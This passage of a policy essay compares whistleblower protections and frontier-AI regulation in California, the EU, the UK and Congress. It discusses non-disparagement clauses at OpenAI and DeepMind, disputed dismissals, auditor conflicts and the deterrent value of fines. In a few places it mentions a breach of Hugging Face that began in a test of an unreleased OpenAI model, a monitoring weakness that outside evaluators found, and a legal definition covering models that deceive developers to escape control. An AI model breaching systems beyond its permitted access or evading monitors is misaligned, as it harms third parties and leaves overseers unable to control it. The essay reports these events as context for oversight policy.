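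Extending the federal standard to AI companies would help the tester, who can show what the model does and how often. Judges have some experience with the standard. Teresa Chambers lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after telling a newspaper that a shortage of officers was endangering the public. The judges in her case considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was, and she got her job back in 2011. But the standard would do less for someone like Jacob Coxon, who warned that the whole race was too dangerous, because a judge could easily find that danger too general to be "specific".

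British law protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is "likely to be endangered", even if nobody has broken the law. The word "likely" could exclude some warnings about AI. In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), a case about breaches of legal duties, an appeal tribunal took it to mean more probable than not. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10%, well short of that. A researcher could reply that a 10% chance of death is itself a danger, so people are already endangered. That seems the more natural reading, but an employee might not want to be the first to test it at a tribunal.

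California took a different approach in SB 53, its frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. It protects warnings about dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face breach did far less harm than that. To be protected, an employee who foresaw the breach and warned about it would have needed reasonable cause to think it pointed to a much greater danger.

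SB 53 also protects staff who report that a company has broken the law itself, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Staff can therefore report a company for breaking a promise about safeguards in its framework. This makes the promise stronger, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep it vague.

The European Union protects whistleblowers only when they report breaches of the law. But its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public, so ignoring such a risk may itself be a breach. This narrows the gap in protection without a separate rule for reports of dangers that break no law.

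### Four laws compared

The European protections come from a 2019 directive on whistleblowers, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The American bill in the last column is not yet law.

| | California (SB 53) | European Union | United Kingdom (Employment Rights Act 1996) | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents | Current and former staff, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and others who learn of a breach through work | Employees and many other workers, including agency staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
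| **Which dangers** | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Actual or very likely breaches of the AI Act | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety, environmental damage, cover-ups | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| **Which channels** | Managers, colleagues with authority to investigate, the state attorney general, federal authorities | An internal channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases | The employer, a lawyer or a listed regulator; the press under strict conditions | The employer, Congress, the Justice Department and federal regulators |
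| **Which remedies** | Court orders and legal costs | Compensation and temporary protection under national law | Compensation without an upper limit; sometimes continued pay until the hearing | The job back, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 covers fewer people than any of the other laws. It protects safety testers but probably not someone who only trains models. Coxon worked on pretraining, so the law might not have protected him even if he had taken evidence of a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general. Other California laws would still have protected him if he had reported something illegal.

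The European rules protect the widest range of people, but few frontier researchers work in the EU. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a secure channel for anonymous reports, which an engineer in San Francisco could use. But if her employer identified and fired her, the directive might not help her in a Californian court. Britain has many more frontier researchers, mainly at Google DeepMind, but no AI regulator for them to report to. Going to the press instead is legally riskier because workers must meet extra conditions to be protected.

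Three of the four laws help employees with the hardest part of a retaliation case, proving why the company acted. In California, an employee has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway. The European directive also makes the employer prove that it had another reason. The American bill takes a similar approach, based on existing federal law.

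### The American bill in Congress

Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that employees would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law, as long as they acted in good faith. A worker who suffered retaliation could win back the job and twice the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also override contracts that force such disputes into private arbitration.

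The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee and stayed there, although 22 groups wrote to support it, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate skip the usual steps. A single senator can block such a request, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains about another bill. Grassley's attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

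It could also become law in two other ways this year. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Negotiators were still working on that bill in late November, but most of the attention was on chip exports (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The draft of a large AI package in the House also included whistleblower protections. Its sponsors split the package into 11 bills and hoped to recombine them for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

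If none of this works, Grassley's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and somebody will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new Congress's plans for AI are still unsettled. Several Democrats sponsored the bill, so it could survive the change of control. For now, an American who reports a danger that breaks no law has to rely on state law, and most states offer little protection.

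### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from ever criticising the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million.

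After Vox reported on the agreements, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and carried his signature. OpenAI removed the clause from its exit papers, told former staff they could keep their shares, and released most of them from the promise.

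It may well be true that OpenAI never took anyone's shares, but the threat could still deter employees from speaking out. If an employee with $2 million of shares thinks there is a 25% chance that the company would take them, speaking out has an expected cost of $500,000. The employee would probably also need a lawyer to find out whether the threat was legal.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked AI companies to:

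- stop using non-disparagement clauses to suppress concerns about risk
- let staff report anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation
- allow open criticism, as long as it protected trade secrets
- not punish people who went public after other channels had failed

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed debate was important, and that it already had an anonymous hotline. The last request is the most controversial because it would let employees decide that the other channels have failed, but British and European law already permit public disclosure in some such cases.

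Publicity changed OpenAI's contracts within days, but the political effects took longer. Grassley wrote to Altman that summer about the company's employment and severance agreements, according to a press release archived by Capitol Releases, and he introduced his bill the following May. Anthropic also admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. These concessions cost the two companies little money and did not require either to change a model.

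### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang in October 2026. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Balesni and Korbak had also helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* shows that OpenAI and the employees it fired disagree on almost every important point. Korbak says a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang says the company fired her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed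 access to the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards. The former employees called the company's reasons pretexts.

OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo said that the company didn't fire people for raising concerns, and that it strongly agreed with the recommendations the three had made in a letter, including that it keep working with outside researchers.

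A company has to be able to dismiss someone who reads an executive's email without permission, but it can also enforce a genuine rule mainly against people it already wants to get rid of. The best way to tell which happened would be to see how OpenAI treated other employees who had broken the same rules. Only OpenAI has those records, though a court could order it to hand them over. Sayidali and colleagues cite another disputed dismissal at OpenAI, in which a senior safety executive lost her job in January within weeks of opposing a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

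The October case also exposes a gap in SB 53. The law protects reports to managers, the attorney general and federal authorities, but it doesn't list outside evaluators. Conversations with METR might therefore have no protection, although the companies' promises to admit evaluators depend on staff speaking frankly to them. British law offers one way to fix this. If an employer authorises a procedure for reporting to an outsider, a report made that way is treated as a report to the employer. American companies could write something similar into their contracts with evaluators, and also agree to tell the evaluator before disciplining anyone for what they told it.

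### DeepMind's lifetime clause

In Britain, two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work revealed that some DeepMind contracts ban criticism of the company for life. Sofia Liguori described the clause to the BBC on 21 October 2026, and Andreas Kirsch published the wording from an agreement he signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Kirsch said the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for whistleblowing. He also said he had complained formally in September and nothing had changed.

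After the interview, some current staff found the same clause in their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion about it. On 30 October a Google executive told staff the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left. Google then said it had recently removed the lifelong part from contracts for new employees. It has not said it will amend existing contracts.

Google's main defence is that nobody now faces a practical threat and that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders internally. But an executive's assurance is easier to withdraw than a contract term, so someone who plans to criticise Google in ten years might reasonably want that assurance in writing, which Google could provide in a one-page letter.

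Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 already limits the clause, because it voids any part of an agreement between a worker and an employer that would prevent a protected disclosure. If a DeepMind researcher reasonably believed that a model endangered people's health and reported this in a way the Act protects, Google couldn't use the clause to stop them.

The rest of the clause may still apply. Liguori objected to Google's military contracts largely on moral grounds, and a contract can seem wrong even if it is lawful and exposes no particular person to a danger that the researcher can identify. Section 43J might not protect someone who says so. Even where it does, employees have to know about it to rely on it. One staff member doubted that the ban was enforceable and so thought it must be meant to intimidate people. Google may instead have copied an old clause without much thought,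 but it would intimidate a nervous employee either way.

A ban on criticism is harder to justify than a duty of confidentiality. Google has a legitimate interest in keeping its model designs secret for years after an employee leaves, and a confidentiality clause protects that interest. A non-disparagement clause also restricts opinions based on public information. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped enforcing such clauses against most former staff in 2024 without obvious damage to their businesses, which suggests that Google could do the same.

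### Which companies publish their reporting rules

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies in July 2025, it found that none of the others had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Anthropic had published some commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, including an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy and a promise not to use non-disparagement clauses to discourage people from raising safety concerns.

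SB 53 has since required large developers to have internal reporting channels. Developers must accept anonymous reports, update the person who made the report every month, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. But they don't have to publish their procedures, so job candidates may still be unable to compare them across companies.

Publishing a whistleblowing policy would let outsiders check whether it covers dangers that are legal or only illegal conduct, who investigates a complaint about the chief executive, and whether a report can go straight to the board. It wouldn't show whether the policy works. OpenAI was the first to publish its policy, and it also faces the most serious public accusations of retaliation. Companies could also publish yearly figures on how many safety reports they received, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who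 made them had left a year later. A company with few reports would have to combine some figures to avoid identifying people.

### Who detects wrongdoing, and what rewards change

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, is the best-known study of who exposes corporate wrongdoing. It examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed more than the SEC.

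In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost important responsibilities for blowing the whistle. That share is higher than Beri and Baker's figure for retaliation, partly because it relies on the employees' own allegations.

Financial rewards seemed to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The American government pays for much of the country's health care, so a fraud there often cheats the government. Under the False Claims Act, an employee can then sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Other differences between health care and other industries may explain part of the gap. Dyck and his colleagues found no evidence that the rewards had produced more frivolous lawsuits.

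Beri and Baker found that at least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers they studied had a moral motive, and only 27% a financial one. This doesn't contradict the earlier study. Only four had used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so most had no reward to motivate them. People can also want to do the right thing and need money to live on if they do it. Some researchers worry that payment would weaken people's moral motives, but Beri and Baker report that experiments on this have had conflicting results.

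They suggest that an AI whistleblower office should pay whistleblowers a share of any fine. The SEC pays between 10% and 30%, and they would go higher where fines are low. This would be hard to adapt to today's AI laws. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward for one violation would be at most $300,000, much less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. In the EU, a maker of general-purpose models can face a fine of 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, that is €600 million, and even a 10% reward would be €60 million. Replacing a whistleblower's lost pay and shares would be fairer than either reward, and would tempt fewer opportunists.

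None of the four laws in the table pays a reward, but a few AI employees could qualify for one under other laws. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, an employee who knows that it has misled investors about its safety record could report this to the SEC and might receive part of the penalty. Legal 500 gives a similar example, in which a company exaggerates what its AI can do. But these laws reward people for exposing deception, so if a company tells investors that its model might be catastrophic and releases it anyway, employees have no fraud to report.

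### Secrets, mistakes and grudges

Companies have good reasons to worry about disclosure. An employee could give a journalist details of an unpatched security flaw, or a method that a model had found for making a dangerous virus. Even a careful account of a failed test could help a rival.

Whistleblower laws can guard trade secrets by protecting only disclosures to people who can keep them confidential. SB 53 does this by leaving journalists off its list of approved recipients. A 2016 federal law also lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer without liability, but only to report a suspected violation of the law. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore be sued for revealing trade secrets, even if another law protects her job. Congress could close this gap by extending the exemption to reports of substantial and specific dangers.

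Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that companies use trade secrecy to keep their algorithms from scrutiny, and that protecting whistleblowers is one way to counter that secrecy. She gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who risked a lawsuit for breaking nondisclosure agreements when he revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested data from millions of Facebook profiles. Federal investigations followed. Wylie went to the press, but most American proposals would not protect employees who do that. Under those proposals, an employee would have no other protected channel if officials ignored a confidential warning.

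The British and European approach, which lets people go public in narrow circumstances, seems better for this reason. A version for AI could allow public disclosure only after an authority has missed a deadline, and could exclude model weights and instructions for weapons altogether.

Whistleblowers can also be wrong. The usual legal standard is a reasonable belief, which protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who lie. A protected report may still be false, so somebody has to investigate it. Suppose an AI office receives 1,000 reports and 20 are right. If its investigators correctly uphold 18 of those but wrongly uphold 2% of the other 980, they will uphold about 38 reports, and roughly half of them will be false. Beri and Baker argue that false reports do little harm if they rarely succeed, but preventing them from succeeding takes many skilled investigators. The SEC received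 nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and had a whistleblower team of perhaps 30 to 50 people to handle them.

An advice service could reduce the number of mistaken reports that reach investigators. Beri and Baker suggest it could help an employee judge whether there is reasonable cause to think a violation has occurred. An independent engineer might need only an hour to resolve the question for the tester with the missing records, or to tell her which test to run next. The service would need the same duty of confidentiality as a lawyer.

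Some whistleblowers have selfish motives. At least a third of those in Beri and Baker's study held a grudge, and an AI researcher who is about to join a rival might want to delay a former employer's release. But an angry employee can still be right about a failed test. Until 2013, Britain protected whistleblowers only if they acted in good faith. Now a tribunal can instead reduce a worker's compensation by up to 25% for acting in bad faith. An American law could likewise separate the truth of a warning from the character of the person who gives it.

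Most of these designs depend on an official who understands the evidence and can act before the release date. Even if the tester follows every rule, reports to the attorney general and keeps her job, the company could still release the model three weeks later.

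## Regulation and independent inspection

The tester's warning would do more good if the official who received it could block the release, or at least penalize the company for it. A law can penalize dangerous releases by every company, which also helps a company that would like to wait but fears falling behind its rivals.

In the worked example, a conscientious company with an h of 3 released its model because its rival, with an h of 1, was going to release anyway. Suppose a law adds 1.5 to each company's expected loss from releasing. The conscientious company's h rises to 4.5, so it waits whatever its rival does. The rival's h rises to only 2.5, which isn't enough to make it wait if the other company releases, but it can see that the other company will wait, so it does better by waiting too. Each company now gets 5, whereas without the law they got 2 and 4.

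A company can therefore sincerely want a rule that restricts it, as long as the rule also restricts its rivals. If the rule covered only the conscientious company, that company would wait and get 1, while its rival would release and get 6.

### When a fine is too small to matter

A fine adds less to h than its size suggests, because the company may never have to pay it. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. In a hypothetical case, a company with a yearly turnover of $40 billion could release a model a month early, and make an extra $200 million in profit, by skipping safety work the law requires. The regulator has a one in four chance of catching it.

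The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for makers of general-purpose models. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

| | EU AI Act | SB 53, one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fine | $1.2 billion | $1 million |
| Expected penalty | $300 million | $250,000 |
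| Expected result of releasing early | A loss of $100 million | A gain of $199.75 million |

The largest European fine deters this company as long as the chance of detection is above about 17%. SB 53's $1 million penalty wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain, because the company would gain $200 million. With a 25% chance of detection, the company would have to commit 800 violations before the expected penalty under SB 53 matched that gain.

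But regulators rarely impose the largest fine. If the European Commission charged a third of it, the expected penalty would be $100 million, less than the company's gain. If the month were worth $500 million, even the largest fine would deter the company only if the chance of detection were above 42%. Doubling that chance deters a company as much as doubling the fine, which is one reason to protect insiders who report violations.

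Companies that break these laws risk more than fines. A lawsuit can expose embarrassing documents, and a company that markets itself as safe may fear the publicity more than the fine. European officials can also order a company to withdraw a model, which would end the profit from releasing it early.

### What four laws require

| Law | What a large developer must do | Who checks | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
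| EU AI Act | Reduce serious risks, whatever it has promised | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The attorney general, without routine audits | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
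| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, with a yearly audit from 2028 | An independent auditor and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding but lets the company decide what to promise. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a company's framework to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, without setting the thresholds itself. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore lawfully drop its unconditional promise to pause as long as it explained why, which it did. The law makes it riskier to break a promise secretly, but a company can still weaken one openly just before a release.

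Developers must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. But most of the definition of a critical safety incident covers only events that have killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic damage. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, unless the developer designed a test to provoke the deception. OpenAI may not have had to report the breach of Hugging Face under this definition, since it injured nobody and began in a test.

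DLA Piper (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar apart from the audits in Illinois. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, campaigners had also wanted audits in California and New York, but the final laws left them out. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model for state regulation, which would spare companies much of the trouble of complying with different rules. Only the attorneys general can enforce the three laws, so a person harmed by a model can't use them to sue.

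The European law is much stronger because it doesn't depend on what a company has promised. Since August 2025, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and have the model restricted or withdrawn. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they were selling in Europe before the duties began.

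A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, follow it and report to the AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, although it still has to obey the Act. The Act's main gap is that it applies only to models that companies put on the European market. A company could release a model in the United States before finishing the safety work and bring it to Europe afterwards.

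### How an outsider checks a promise

In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company has done what its safety framework says. An adequacy review examines whether the framework is good enough to keep the danger acceptable. A company with a weak framework could pass every compliance review.

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) explain how a compliance review could work. The reviewer can start by turning each promise into something they can check. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model for hacking ability before its employees use it. The reviewer could ask for a list of models and, for each one, a dated test report, the name of whoever approved it, and a log of when employees first used the model. If employees were using a model in March and its test report is from May, the company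 has broken its promise.

The reviewer may need several kinds of access:

- policies and organisation charts, which show how the company is supposed to work
- internal reports, which show how it puts the policies into practice
- interviews with staff, who can say whether people follow the procedures
- technical systems, such as monitoring tools and code

Inspectors can miss serious problems if they review only documents. For instance, someone who read only OpenAI's monitoring policy would probably have missed the weakness that METR and Redwood Research found in the monitoring itself.

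Homewood and colleagues also describe how little a review can involve. In their least demanding version, an accounting firm reads documents about how the company governs itself, the company announces that a review took place, and a bad result does not delay anything the company does. In the most demanding version, the reviewer uses all four kinds of access and brings in specialists, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Only the most demanding version would give a rival much reason to believe that the company is being careful. That belief matters in an assurance game and for the clause on rivals in OpenAI's framework.

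Wider access also creates risks. A study cited by Homewood and colleagues found that outside firms were responsible for 247 security incidents at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce this risk by letting reviewers read sensitive documents only on site and recording which files they open. Employees may also withhold information in interviews, especially after OpenAI's dismissals in October.

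### When the company pays the auditor

Illinois will let companies choose and pay their auditors, as the White House accord does. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which set out the audit in May, offers some protection by banning fees that depend on the result and barring either side from having a financial interest in the other. It isn't clear whether that would rule out Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic. These terms also don't stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

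The auditor would see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The company could require the auditor to read this material on site and restrict note-taking. The company would then publish the auditor's report, but could first remove trade secrets and security details. Even the attorney general would receive a redacted copy, so an official who suspected that the company had hidden something embarrassing might have trouble proving it.

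Inspection can fail badly when a company pays its own inspector. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed in 2001. In response, Congress banned auditors from selling most other services to the listed companies they audit and created a body to inspect auditors.

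Better evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. For about half of the 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

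States could copy this for AI by having an official assign the auditor and charging companies a fee to cover the cost. This would be harder to do well than it was in Gujarat, because measuring smoke is simpler than judging a frontier model, and few organisations are qualified to judge one. MultiState points out that the delay until 2028 allows time to build the expertise. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah legislators are also considering how to prevent conflicts of interest if they make audits compulsory.

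### What Congress might do

The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three main tiers of requirements. Anyone who trains a frontier model would have to publish information about it and report serious incidents. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly compliance audit. Developers with at least $10 billion of such spending and over $5 billion in revenue would also need a federally licensed verifier.

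The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws requires this kind of adequacy review. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary renewed it on new findings. The company could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

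The bill's ordinary fines would still be too small to deter the company in the earlier calculation. At $1 million per violation per day, one violation lasting 30 days would cost at most $30 million. With a one in four chance of detection, the expected penalty would be at most $7.5 million, against a gain of $200 million. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, or $300 million over the month, and the officials who had just issued the order would be watching for violations. Wilful defiance would also be a crime. The bill would therefore restrain a company mainly through the power to stop a model.

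As introduced, the bill would also override the main parts of the laws in California, New York and Illinois by stopping states from regulating frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reporting. An earlier draft, from June, would have gone further by suspending state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

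Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses, she outlined a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan hasn't released the full text.

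Even the July version would give officials more power over a dangerous model than the state laws it would replace. But states could no longer tighten their own rules in those areas if the technology changed and Congress failed to act. Trahan's new version avoids that problem, though companies would face rules that vary more from state to state, and courts would have to decide which state laws are stronger.

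Two other bills have support from both parties. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says the bill covers systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

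Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats from January, so a bill would need support from at least four Republicans. President Trump could also veto it. He wrote in September that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". His December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia said in December that he wasn't confident Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group, didn't expect one either, Keith reports. In the meantime, American companies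 face mainly state laws with small fines.

### Do officials know enough?

Companies know much more about their models than officials do, and Butler questions whether existing federal agencies have the expertise to oversee AI. But an inspector can notice that a company ran a safety test after the release instead of before it without knowing how to train a model. This gap matters more when someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

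Governments can narrow the gap by hiring specialists, as Britain has done for its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models itself. They can also write regular reviews into law. California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Updates may be needed because the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a dangerous model might eventually need fewer.

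Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told the same panel that legislators must first define what an AI audit would measure. He is right about adequacy reviews, because nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a model is safe. His point is a weaker reason to delay compliance audits, because auditors can already check a company against its own framework.

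### Companies that ask for rules and lobby against them

Sam Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 to create an agency that would license the most capable models. TIME reported a month later that OpenAI had lobbied the EU in 2022 to keep its general-purpose systems from counting as high-risk under the AI Act. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill much stricter than SB 53, arguing that Congress should make the rules. Anthropic asked legislators to limit the state's power to act before a disaster happened. After they amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

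A company can want regulation and still think a particular bill is badly written. But supporting regulation in general commits a company to nothing, so it is weak evidence of sincerity when the company opposes the specific rules most likely to bind it. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI backed SB 315 despite opposition from industry trade groups (da Costa, *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*). These endorsements are better evidence, although both laws carry small fines.

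Companies and their executives can also oppose regulation through outside groups. CCIA, Schruers's trade group, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, a figure that relies on the group's own assumptions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

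Bills often get weaker as they pass through a legislature. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists changes to SB 53 that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and kept companies' risk assessments of internally used models from the public. It doesn't identify who requested the changes. The lower fine mattered less than it appears, because even a $10 million fine meant an expected penalty of only $2.5 million in the earlier calculation.

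Lobbying is a reason to watch how legislators write the rules, but it isn't a reason to let companies regulate themselves. A company that can persuade a legislature to weaken a law can weaken its own safety framework much more easily. Legislators could require companies to publish their positions on each bill, including those they pay trade groups to argue for, so that voters can compare them with their chief executives' public statements.

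### Small companies and foreign rivals

Rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends it. Suppose a framework, its tests and an audit cost $5 million a year. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue would spend about 0.01% of it on these, while one with $50 million would spend 10%. Large companies might welcome the cost if it kept new rivals out, which is the regulatory capture David Sacks alleged.

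The state laws largely avoid this by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models mainly have to publish basic information and report serious incidents. Schruers argues that differing state rules fall hardest on small businesses, but that objection applies better to broad AI laws than to these. The exemption also carries a risk, since a small company could build a dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53 and said that further legislation might then be necessary.

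Foreign rivals are harder to regulate. According to Saxena, Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said that competition with China is the argument he hears against safety rules. In the worked example, a foreign company with an h of 1 would release regardless of American law, so a rule strong enough to make American companies wait would give those companies the worst payoff.

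How much American companies lose by delaying a release depends on how close the rival is. If the rival is six months behind, they could spend two extra months on safety and keep their lead, but if it is two weeks behind, the same delay could put the rival ahead. Most duties in the American laws, such as publishing a framework or paying for an audit, needn't delay a release by much. An emergency order could, but the FRONTIER Act would allow officials to issue one only for an imminent catastrophic risk, when releasing first would be worth least.

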